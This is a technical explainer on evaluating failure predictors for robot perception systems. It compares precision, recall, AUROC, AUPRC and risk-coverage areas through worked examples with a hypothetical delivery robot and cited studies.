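# Evaluation metrics for failure prediction and what closed-loop safety requires

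## What a failure predictor does and the four ways it can turn out

A failure predictor is a model that scores how likely each output of a robot's perception system, or each run of the robot, is to fail. The perception system is the software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into information about the surroundings, such as that a person stands ahead, the lane bends left, or the floor is clear. When the score is high enough, the predictor raises an alarm and the robot switches from its normal plan to a safer one, such as stopping. Engineers also call it a monitor, a failure detector or an introspection model.

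In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that the neural networks used for perception learn their task from examples and have no written specification, that they have far too many possible inputs to test, and that they can be wrong with high confidence. No amount of testing before release will therefore find every error, so a robot needs a failure predictor to catch the remaining ones while it is moving.

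In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) tested an early failure predictor on a small drone that flew through dense forest by camera. They trained the predictor to tell, from the images alone, when the drone's vision system would misjudge which flight paths were free of obstacles. It gave every frame a score between 0 and 1. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and shifted position without turning, because sudden rotation was one of the things its vision system handled worst. The drone resumed normal planning once the score had come back down.

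### From score to fallback

A delivery robot that drives along city pavements by camera has the same parts. Its perception system keeps reporting whether the way ahead is clear, and the failure predictor gives each report a score. The designers set a threshold in advance. If the score is below the threshold, the robot acts on the report. If the score reaches it, the predictor raises an alarm and the fallback takes over, so the robot brakes and waits, or calls a person.

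Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, write this arrangement as a switch. With *s* for the score, *t* for the threshold and *u* for the command sent to the motors:

*u* = the normal controller's command if *s* < *t*, and the fallback's command otherwise.

Their own example is a simulated light aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline at 5 metres per second. Each image that raises an alarm slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second, so a long enough series of alarms stops it. Normal control resumes at the first image without an alarm.

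The benefit of switching depends on the fallback. Ferreira and colleagues list the usual fallbacks as a simpler controller, a human driver or emergency braking, and note that each is unsuitable in some situations. A human may react too slowly when the danger is close, and braking hard on a motorway creates a new danger. Falling back is easier for pavement robots. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes robots that pass control to a remote operator when they meet something they cannot resolve, and cites a fleet in Seoul that covers 99.2 percent of its distance without human help.

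That last number is impressive, but it doesn't measure failure prediction, because it counts needed and unneeded interventions together and leaves out failures where no operator stepped in. Judging a predictor requires counting these cases separately.

### The four outcomes

Every case the predictor handles either is a failure or is not, and either raises an alarm or does not. That leaves four possibilities.

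| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | caught failure (true positive) | missed failure (false negative) |
| No failure | false alarm (false positive) | correct silence (true negative) |

Five ratios follow from the four counts.

- Missed-failure rate = missed failures ÷ all failures.
- Recall = caught failures ÷ all failures, which is 1 minus the missed-failure rate.
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all non-failures.
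- Precision = caught failures ÷ all alarms.
- Base rate = all failures ÷ all cases.

The missed-failure rate is calculated only over failures and the false-alarm rate only over non-failures, so neither depends on how common failures are. Precision does, because it is calculated over all alarms, which can come from either group.

Filling in the table is hard for a real robot that stops when the alarm sounds, because stopping hides whether it would have failed. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) tested a predictor that could make a drone stop and land as it flew among obstacles. A failure was a collision, and any alarm before the collision counted as a catch. The team repeated every stopped run with the predictor switched off to see whether the drone would crash. Over 15 runs on an ordinary course, they counted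 2 caught failures, 12 correct silences, 1 false alarm and no missed failures. On a second course, with extra obstacles hidden behind the first ones, they counted 9 caught failures, 4 correct silences, 2 false alarms and no missed failures.

All of these counts are for a single threshold, and changing it moves some cases from one column to another. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), an extension of the runway work, first set the alarm threshold at a predicted failure probability of 0.5, then lowered it to 0.019. Average recall on the test images rose from 98.0 to 99.2 percent. Accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, fell from 94.3 to 89.8 percent because many harmless images now set off the alarm. In clear weather on one runway that was not in the training data, recall rose by half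 a percentage point while accuracy fell by more than twelve points. A threshold together with the two error rates it produces is called an operating point, and choosing one means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each failure caught.

### Two predictors with opposite weaknesses

A made-up example shows how differently two predictors can behave under that choice. The delivery robot goes through 10,000 situations and produces one perception output in each. Of these outputs, 9,800 are correct and 200 are wrong. The wrong outputs are the failures, so the base rate is 2 percent.

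Predictor A scores 180 of the failures higher than any correct output and the remaining 20 lower than any correct output. Those 20 are the confident mistakes, such as when the robot takes a glass door for open space and the predictor detects nothing unusual in the image.

Predictor B scores 980 of the correct outputs higher than every failure and the other 8,820 lower than every failure. It has no blind spot, but it raises false alarms. Perhaps it flags every puddle and hard shadow, even though the perception system handles them correctly.

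The natural threshold for A lies just under its 180 high-scoring failures. For B it lies just under the 200 failures, so the 980 correct outputs that score higher also raise alarms.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught failures | 180 | 200 |
| Missed failures | 20 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 980 |
| Correct silences | 9,800 | 8,820 |
| Missed-failure rate | 10% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 10% |
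| Precision | 100% | 16.9% |

Changing the threshold can't fix A or B, because their weaknesses are in the order of the scores, and a threshold only splits that order in two. To catch even one of A's last 20 failures, the threshold must be below the scores of all 9,800 correct outputs, and then the robot brakes almost every time. Any threshold that catches even one of B's failures also raises all 980 false alarms. Yet AUROC, the usual one-number summary of the order, is the same for both.

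Which is better depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless stop. Accuracy is a poor way to choose between them. A classifies 99.8 percent of the situations correctly and B 90.2 percent, but a predictor that never raises an alarm would score 98 percent, higher than B, while missing all 200 failures. Farid and colleagues show the same problem in a small mathematical model where noise hides part of the robot's true state. When one case in eight is a failure, the rule with the fewest total errors is to never predict failure, even with unlimited training data. They therefore weight the rates of missed failures and false alarms separately, so that missed failures don't count for less just because failures are rare.

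### Why precision falls when failures are rare

B's precision is 16.9 percent, so about five in six of its alarms are false, even though its false-alarm rate is only 10 percent. This happens because correct outputs outnumber failures by 49 to 1, so 10 percent of the correct outputs is nearly five times the number of failures.

The general relation takes one line. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. Out of *N* cases, *bN* are failures and the predictor catches *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* cases produce *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false alarms. Hence

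precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Now suppose the perception system improves, so that failures become rarer, while B's recall stays at 100 percent and its false-alarm rate stays at 10 percent.

| Failures in 10,000 situations | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 52.6% |
| 200 | 200 | 980 | 16.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 998 | 2.0% |
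| 2 | 2 | about 1,000 | 0.2% |

The predictor is the same in every row. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows the same effect with 20 cases. With ten positives and ten negatives, a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 give a precision of 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, the same two rates give a precision of 0.33.

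A keeps its precision as failures become rarer only because its false-alarm rate is exactly zero, which is unrealistic for a real predictor. With a rate of 0.1 percent, its precision would be about 95 percent at 200 failures in 10,000 but only about 15 percent at 2 in 10,000. The formula also shows that for at least half of all alarms to be real, *f* must not exceed *rb* ÷ (1 − *b*), which is roughly the base rate when failures are rare. A robot whose perception fails once in ten thousand outputs therefore needs a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in ten thousand to meet that condition.

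Researchers worked out the same arithmetic for other alarms in the 1990s. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) shows that car collisions are so rare that only a small share of collision warnings will be real, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of software that detects computer break-ins.

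In the drone runs, precision was higher on the course with the worse false alarm rate, because that course had more crashes to predict. On the ordinary course, 1 of the 13 safe runs set off a false alarm, and 2 of the 3 alarms were real. On the course with hidden obstacles, 2 of the 6 safe runs set off a false alarm, but 9 of the 11 alarms were real. With so few runs and a separately trained predictor for each course, these figures can't be used to rank the two, but they show why precision measured on a test course full of hazards will not carry over to a quiet street.

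### What counts as a failure

All of this assumes that someone has decided which cases are failures. That is easy for a system that sorts images into categories, because each label is either right or wrong. Most robots need more than labels. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes missed objects, phantom objects, wrong classes and wrong parameters, such as an object's position. Wrong parameters have no natural cutoff for failure, since every measured position is off by some amount. Ferreira and colleagues note that such an error counts as a failure only once someone has chosen how large an error to tolerate.

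Testers also need a convention for what counts as a missed object. In *LFA*, a recent failure predictor for driving cameras, Keser and Knoll (2026) call an image a failure if the detector misses at least one labelled object. They reject the older practice of labelling images by average detection quality, because a good average can hide one missed pedestrian. Their rule still depends on human labels, and they trace some false alarms to images where the annotators had left out distant vehicles or a bicycle. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lets testers decide whether an object that goes undetected for a single video frame counts as a miss, as long as they make the decision explicit.

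Failure can also be defined as the robot crashing, regardless of the perception output. The two runway papers compared this definition with an error threshold on the same simulated scenes. From some starting positions, the network badly misjudged where the aircraft was, but the aircraft stayed on the runway, presumably because the rest of the control system compensated. The aircraft also ran off the runway in some cases where the error was small. Changing the threshold changed which cases the two definitions disagreed on, but did not eliminate the disagreement.

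Suppose that only 50 of the delivery robot's 200 wrong outputs would lead to a collision. If we redefine failure as collision, B still catches every failure, but its precision drops from 16.9 to 4.2 percent, because 150 alarms that used to be right are now false. A's missed-failure rate depends on how many of its 20 missed outputs would lead to a collision. It falls from 10 percent to zero if none would, and rises to 40 percent if all would. This example is simplified by assuming that correct outputs never cause a crash. On the runway, crashes were sometimes caused by small errors that any reasonable tolerance would have passed as correct.

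## The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives a failure predictor one recall and one false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. AUROC is the area under that curve, and researchers use it more than any other number to compare failure predictors.

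### Drawing the curve

Suppose a predictor has scored seven outputs. Three are failures, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and four are correct, with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The threshold starts so high that no output raises an alarm, then moves down past one output at a time.

| Threshold | Output just passed | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | failure | 1/3 | 0 |
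| 0.8 | correct | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | failure | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | correct | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | failure | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | correct | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | correct | 1 | 1 |

The curve moves up by a third when the threshold passes a failure, because there are three failures, and right by a quarter when it passes a correct output. Every ROC curve starts at the bottom left, where the predictor never raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where it always does. A perfect predictor's curve runs up the left edge and then along the top, so its area is 1. If the scores are unrelated to failure, recall and the false-alarm rate rise together, and the area is about 0.5.

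In the example, the area consists of four columns, one for each step to the right. Each is 1/4 wide, and their heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

### The area as a probability

AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. The three failures and four correct outputs make 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The failure at 0.9 outscores all four correct outputs, the one at 0.7 outscores three, and the one at 0.3 outscores two. That makes 9 pairs out of 12, or 0.75 again.

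The columns explain why the two numbers agree. The curve steps right when the threshold passes a non-failure, and its height at that point is the share of failures with higher scores than that non-failure. Adding up the columns therefore averages this share over all the non-failures, which gives the share of all pairs that are in the right order. If a failure and a non-failure have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally, cutting that pair's small rectangle in half. This is why a tie counts as half. With *m* failures and *n* non-failures,

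AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ *mn*.

Predictors A and B from the delivery robot example have very different curves, but the area under each is 0.9. As A's threshold falls, it first passes 180 failures and no correct outputs, so the curve rises along the left edge to a recall of 0.9. The curve then stays flat while the threshold passes the 9,800 correct outputs, and rises to a recall of 1 at the right edge. The area under it is a rectangle 1 wide and 0.9 high. B's curve runs along the bottom to a false-alarm rate of 0.1, rises straight up to a recall of 1, and continues along the top. The area under it is a rectangle 0.9 wide and 1 high.

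Counting pairs gives the same result. Of the 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs, A orders 180 × 9,800 correctly and B orders 200 × 8,820 correctly. Both products are 1,764,000, so both areas are exactly 0.90.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses AUROC in another form, as 1 minus the average false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen failure. For B, that rate is 10 percent for every failure. For A, it is zero for nine failures in ten and 100 percent for the tenth, so the average is also 10 percent, although none of A's failures gives a rate near that.

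### What AUROC does not depend on

AUROC requires no choice of threshold. That helps early in research, when nobody has decided how many needless stops a robot may make, and it prevents a lucky choice of threshold from making a poor predictor look good. It is a drawback once the robot has to run at one threshold. Keser and Knoll tested failure predictors for the object detector DETR on urban driving images. Their own predictor had the highest AUROC, 0.912, but missed 21 percent of the failures, while a simpler one with an AUROC of 0.891 missed 6 percent. AUROC is an average and two ROC curves can cross, so the higher value does not demonstrate better separation across all operating points, as Keser and Knoll claim it does. A lower threshold might have caught the missed failures, but with more false alarms.

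One remedy is to measure only part of the area. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) averages recall over false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.4, leaving out higher rates, at which a robot would be stopping constantly. It also counts only alarms that come by the time of the failure. Cutting the range at 0.4 breaks the tie between A and B. A still gets 0.90, but B drops to 0.75 because it catches no failures in the first quarter of the range.

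The base rate doesn't affect AUROC either, because it doesn't change either of the two rates on the graph. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two test groups, one with 50 percent positives and one with 5 percent. Their ROC curves are identical, with an AUROC of 0.934. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing results from test sets with different shares of failures, as long as the failures are equally hard to detect.

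That condition is easy to break. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) evaluates monitors for a network that maps road lanes from a car's cameras, and defines failure as an average lane error above a chosen distance. Raising that distance from 0.3 to 0.75 metres cut the share of failures from 80.4 to 13.8 percent, while the AUROC of one monitor stayed between 0.703 and 0.781. The change in distance altered which frames counted as failures as well as how many, so this modest variation in AUROC can't be attributed to the base rate.

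The drawback is that AUROC does not reflect precision. As failures become rarer, B's AUROC stays at 0.90 while its precision drops towards zero.

AUROC also doesn't measure the accuracy of the perception system. This is harmless when every predictor monitors the same system, but some methods change the system, for instance by training it differently. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that each such method then has its own set of failures to detect. A method that makes the system less accurate can raise its AUROC if the new failures are easy to detect.

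The effect can be large. Suppose a change to the delivery robot's perception system turns 800 correct outputs into failures, all so obvious that A scores them above every correct output. A now ranks 980 of 1,000 failures at the top, and its AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.98. But the robot still misses the same 20 failures, and it now stops 980 times instead of 180. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues instead recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which also reflects the classifier's errors.

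AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare predictors whose scores are in different units, such as a distance and a probability. They can also use it to evaluate scores that are badly wrong as probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a network trained to read handwritten digits had an average confidence of 86 percent on the digits it got wrong, yet ranking the digits by that confidence gave an AUROC of 0.97.

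A robot compares each score with a fixed threshold, so the scale of the scores matters in use. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robot arms run by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They set each predictor's threshold on successful runs in familiar conditions, then changed the conditions. In one group of simulated tasks where the objects looked different, a predictor based on the spread of the robot's planned movements had an AUROC of 0.848. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of non-failures without an alarm, was only 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The scores were still in a good order under the changed conditions, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

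### The precision-recall curve

When failures are rare, many researchers use precision instead of the false-alarm rate. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The usual estimate of the area under this curve (AUPRC) is average precision, the mean of the precisions with the threshold set at each failure's score. For the seven outputs above, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the average precision is 0.76.

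A predictor with random scores has an AUPRC of about the base rate of failures, so an AUPRC value means little without that rate. The comparison below shows A and B again, at the original 2 percent failure rate and in a set where half the outputs are failures.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average precision, 2% failures | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Average precision, 50% failures | 0.95 | 0.76 |

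At a 2 percent failure rate, A has a precision of 1 for the first 180 failures it catches and about 0.02 for the last 20. B raises 980 false alarms before it catches its first failure, so its precision starts near zero and never exceeds 0.169.

The same dependence appears in real data. In *Model validation in machine learning*, average precision fell from 0.918 to 0.463 between the two groups whose ROC curves were identical. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 0.97 for the digit reader and 0.87 for a network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. The digit reader had the lower AUPRC, 0.48 compared with 0.62. But it was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for the photograph network, so the digit reader's AUPRC was much further above chance.

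AUPRC, unlike AUROC, also depends on which class is treated as positive. With correct answers as the positive class, the digit reader's AUPRC was 1.00 to two decimals, but random scores would have given 0.98.

*meval* (2025), a software toolbox for testing models, includes the precision-recall-gain curve, a rescaled curve that corrects for the base rate. The area under it can be undefined when the sample is small and positives are rare, as is often the case in robot testing.

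### Which curve to use when failures are rare

The conventional advice is to prefer precision and recall to the ROC curve. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats it, on the grounds that a large number of false positives can still be a small share of the negatives. *VAE-Inf* (2026) gives similar advice and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC the better measure under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. McDermott and colleagues argue that the claim is false, and their case rests on a formula for AUPRC that matches the one for AUROC. With the threshold again at the score of a random failure,

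AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × the average of (false-alarm rate ÷ share of all cases that raise an alarm),

where *b* is the base rate. The only new ingredient that depends on the predictor is the division. At high thresholds few cases raise an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is divided by a small number and mistakes there weigh heavily.

McDermott and colleagues then consider the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, swapping a failure with the non-failure just above it. Every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more when the pair is near the top. When missed failures have serious consequences, thresholds are low and the important mistakes are near the bottom of the ranking, among failures that the predictor scores as safe. AUPRC gives those mistakes the least weight. They therefore recommend AUROC in that case, and AUPRC when false positives have serious consequences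 and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

Another of their proofs gives the fairness condition. If positives are far rarer in one group than in another, and the scores in the first group match the true frequencies, then the swap that raises AUPRC most is almost certainly in the second group. Similarly, a team that selected predictors by AUPRC could favour improvements at night over improvements by day if most failures happen at night.

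Their argument against AUPRC is stronger than their argument for AUROC. By their own reasoning, a metric for settings where misses are serious should give extra weight to mistakes at the bottom of the ranking, and AUROC doesn't. In the delivery robot example, A scores far higher than B on AUPRC, although A can catch 20 of its failures only by stopping for nearly everything. If those failures are glass doors, A is the wrong choice. The two score equally on AUROC, which is better but still gives no reason to choose B. But AUPRC does penalize B's 980 needless stops, and a robot that stops that often may not be worth running.

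Later work mostly treats AUROC and AUPRC as measuring different things. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that AUPRC is lower under imbalance because it measures something else, not because AUROC overestimates performance. It also warns against confusing how rare an event is with how serious a wrong prediction is. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in systems that learn by trial and error, uses AUROC as its main measure and AUPRC as a secondary one.

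*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC because it aims for the highest recall that keeps the share of false detections under a limit. AUROC puts no limit on that share, and AUPRC does the reverse by fixing a minimum recall and then maximizing precision.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reported both areas, along with precision at 90 percent recall, for a contest to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus, with 100 healthy images for each cancerous one. Several of the 11 teams separated the two kinds of image well overall, but precision was low for most. For a robot that has to act on its alarms, a measure like precision at a fixed recall is more informative than either area.

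### How AUROC became the usual score

Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to establish standard tasks and metrics for error detection. Accuracy is a poor metric when errors are rare, and choosing a single threshold requires deciding how to trade misses against false alarms. They used AUROC, which avoids both problems, but cautioned that it is not ideal when the base rates of the two classes differ greatly, and also reported AUPRC. In a footnote, they offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, that puts the border between good and excellent at 0.90, where A and B would both fall.

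In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues described research on detecting misclassifications as relying exclusively on ranking metrics such as AUROC. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines failure prediction as telling wrong predictions from right ones by their confidence ranking. Using AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found in that paper that many popular methods for improving a network's confidence estimates made it worse at predicting its failures.

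Robotics papers still tend to present AUROC as their main result. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use a robot's internal activity to estimate how far it has got with a task, and raise an alarm when it falls behind schedule. Their stated goal is early detection with few false alarms, but they lead with AUROCs of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on real tasks. They score each run by its highest value, which can inflate AUROC when failed runs last longer. Lee and Har also lead with AUROC, which averages 0.866 over 12 groups of simulated tasks, compared with a balanced accuracy of 0.760.

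Advani and colleagues used AUROC to compare monitors that read the lane-mapping network's internal activity with one that used only its finished map. AUROC suited this comparison because the network was the same throughout, so its accuracy could not distort the results. The best internal monitor had an AUROC of 0.780 and the map-only monitor 0.825, which is good evidence that a monitor of this network doesn't need access to its internal activity.

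AUROC is less useful for comparing candidates when they all score close to 1. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading a robot's internal activity. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.991 and 0.988, but the first method raised half as many false alarms as the second.

A few groups use other metrics. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the area under the precision-recall curve as its main measure of reliability, together with a new measure that also accounts for how early the alarm comes.

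## Risk-coverage curves and the areas under them

Risk-coverage curves, unlike AUROC, reflect how many mistakes the perception system makes. They come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough and otherwise pass the case to a person or a slower system. The delivery robot accepts an output by acting on it and rejects one by raising an alarm and braking.

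### Selective risk and coverage

Each threshold gives two numbers:

coverage = accepted outputs ÷ all outputs

selective risk = accepted failures ÷ accepted outputs.

With its threshold just below the scores of its 180 high-scoring failures, predictor A accepts 9,820 of the 10,000 outputs, and 20 of those are failures. Its coverage is 98.2 percent, its selective risk is 0.2 percent, and its missed-failure rate is 10 percent. The two error rates differ because selective risk divides the 20 accepted failures by the 9,820 accepted outputs, while the missed-failure rate divides them by all 200 failures. Selective risk can therefore be low when the perception system is accurate, even if the failure predictor is poor. With no predictor, the robot accepts every output and its selective risk is only 2 percent.

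We draw the curve by accepting outputs one at a time, from the lowest failure score to the highest. The seven outputs from the ROC example give these values. The last column is for a measure defined below.

| Output just accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, correct | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, correct | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3, failure | 3/7 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 0.4, correct | 4/7 | 1/4 | 1/7 |
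| 0.7, failure | 5/7 | 2/5 | 2/7 |
| 0.8, correct | 6/7 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| 0.9, failure | 1 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

As coverage grows, selective risk jumps with each accepted failure and falls gradually as more correct outputs are accepted. At full coverage it equals the overall error rate. When the robot accepts nothing, selective risk is undefined. In *ShiftGuard*, a comparison of five confidence scores for an image classifier, Gogulapati (2026) does not set this undefined value to zero. Setting it to zero would make a predictor that always raises an alarm look perfect.

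A system's accuracy limits what even a perfect failure predictor can achieve. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) states this limit for systems that diagnose rare diseases: if a system is right in a share *p* of all cases and answers a share *c* of them, at most *p* ÷ *c* of its answers can be right. The eight small language models tested in the paper put the correct ultra-rare disease first at most 4.6 percent of the time. If such a model answered only the 10 percent of cases it was most confident about, at most 46 percent of those answers could be right, however good its confidence scores. The delivery robot's perception system is right 98 percent of the time, so at 99 percent coverage at least 1 percent of the accepted outputs must be failures.

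### AURC and excess AURC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages. With *R*ₖ for the selective risk after accepting the *k* lowest-scoring outputs out of *n*,

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

A lower AURC is better. For the seven outputs, it is 0.249. Random scores would give 3/7, or 0.429, on average, because the expected selective risk at every coverage would equal the overall error rate. A perfect ranking, with all four correct outputs before the three failures, would still give 0.137.

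That minimum grows with the error rate, so a high AURC can mean either a bad ranking or an inaccurate system. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, therefore reports AURC relative to reference values, including the random one. A more common correction is excess AURC, which subtracts the minimum:

excess AURC = AURC − AURC of a perfect order.

For the seven outputs, excess AURC is 0.249 − 0.137 = 0.112. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) uses excess AURC to compare hospitals whose scans differ in difficulty, on the grounds that the subtraction removes each hospital's floor.

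The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of accuracy entirely. Suppose the delivery robot's error rate rose from 2 to 10 percent, and predictor A still scored 90 percent of failures above every correct output and the other 10 percent below every correct output. Its AUROC would stay at 0.90, but its excess AURC would rise from 0.014 to 0.055. Excess AURC is therefore a poor way to compare predictors that monitor systems of different accuracy.

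### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace the trouble to the denominator of selective risk. Once an output has passed the threshold, selective risk is the right number for the chance that it is wrong. Averaging it over all thresholds is harder to justify, because each threshold divides by a different number of outputs. They propose dividing by all outputs instead:

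generalized risk = accepted failures ÷ all outputs = selective risk × coverage.

This is the probability that an output is wrong and the robot acts on it anyway. It can only rise as coverage grows, as the last column of the table shows. The area under its curve, AUGRC, lies between 0 and 1/2.

When every output is either right or wrong, AUROC and the perception system's accuracy, *acc*, determine AUGRC. The formula comes from choosing two outputs, X and Y, at random and setting the threshold at X's score. The robot then accepts X and every output with a lower score. AUGRC is the probability that Y is a failure and the robot accepts it, which can happen in two ways.

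- X is correct and Y is a failure, which has probability *acc* × (1 − *acc*). The robot accepts Y only if Y has the lower failure score. That is the wrong order for this pair, and its probability is 1 − AUROC.
- X and Y are both failures, which has probability (1 − *acc*)². Either is equally likely to have the lower score, so the robot accepts Y half the time.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *acc* × (1 − *acc*) + ½ (1 − *acc*)².

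Traub and colleagues derive the same formula by integration. They also describe AUGRC as the chance that two random cases are either both failures or a failure and a correct output ranked in the wrong order. That chance is actually twice AUGRC, because either case could be the one that sets the threshold.

For the seven outputs, AUROC is 0.75 and accuracy is 4/7, so AUGRC is 0.153. Summing each failure's contribution to the area gives the same value. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) shows that each failure contributes (*n* − *r* − ½) ÷ *n*², where *n* is the number of outputs and *r* is the number accepted before that failure. The three failures have 2, 4 and 6 outputs before them, which gives (4.5 + 2.5 + 0.5) ÷ 49 = 0.153.

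If two predictors monitor the same perception system, accuracy is the same for both, so by the formula the one with the higher AUROC always has the lower AUGRC. Jiang and colleagues confirmed the formula to within 0.00001 in their own comparisons and concluded that AUGRC could not serve there as an independent check on AUROC.

### Predictors A and B on the risk-coverage curve

Predictors A and B monitor the same perception system and both have an AUROC of 0.90, so their AUGRCs are also equal, at 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.02 + ½ × 0.02² = 0.00216. Their AURCs, however, differ by more than a factor of six.

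| | A | B | Random scores | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.0145 | 0.0023 | 0.0200 | 0.0002 |
| Excess AURC | 0.0143 | 0.0021 | 0.0198 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.00216 | 0.00216 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 |

A's AURC is closer to that of random scores than to that of a perfect ordering, even though A can catch 90 percent of the failures without any false alarms. The selective risks used to compute the two areas look quite different.

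| Coverage | Selective risk of A | Selective risk of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 88.2% | 0.23% | 0% |
| 88.4% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 0.22% | 2.0% |
| 98.2% | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

B accepts 8,820 correct outputs before its first failure, so its selective risk is zero up to a coverage of 88.2 percent. It then accepts all 200 failures before the 980 correct outputs that it wrongly flags. The curves cross at 88.4 percent, where each predictor has accepted 20 failures. At every higher coverage below 100 percent, A has the lower selective risk, by a factor of about ten for most of that range. A is therefore the better choice for a robot that can brake in at most one situation in ten, even though B has the better AURC.

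### How a few confident failures decide the area

The gap comes from A's 20 confident mistakes on the glass doors. The robot accepts these before anything else, so they count towards the selective risk at every coverage, and at low coverage they make up nearly everything it accepts.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact weight of each failure in AURC. Let *G* be the share of all outputs whose confidence is no higher than that of a given failure, so that *G* is close to 1 for the most confident failures. In a large sample, the failure's weight in AURC is −ln(1 − *G*). This is 0.7 for a failure in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, and it has no upper limit as the sample grows. In AUGRC the weight is *G*, so it never exceeds 1.

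| Failures | Number | Average weight in AURC | Average weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's confident mistakes | 20 | 7.19 | 1.00 |
| A's other failures | 180 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
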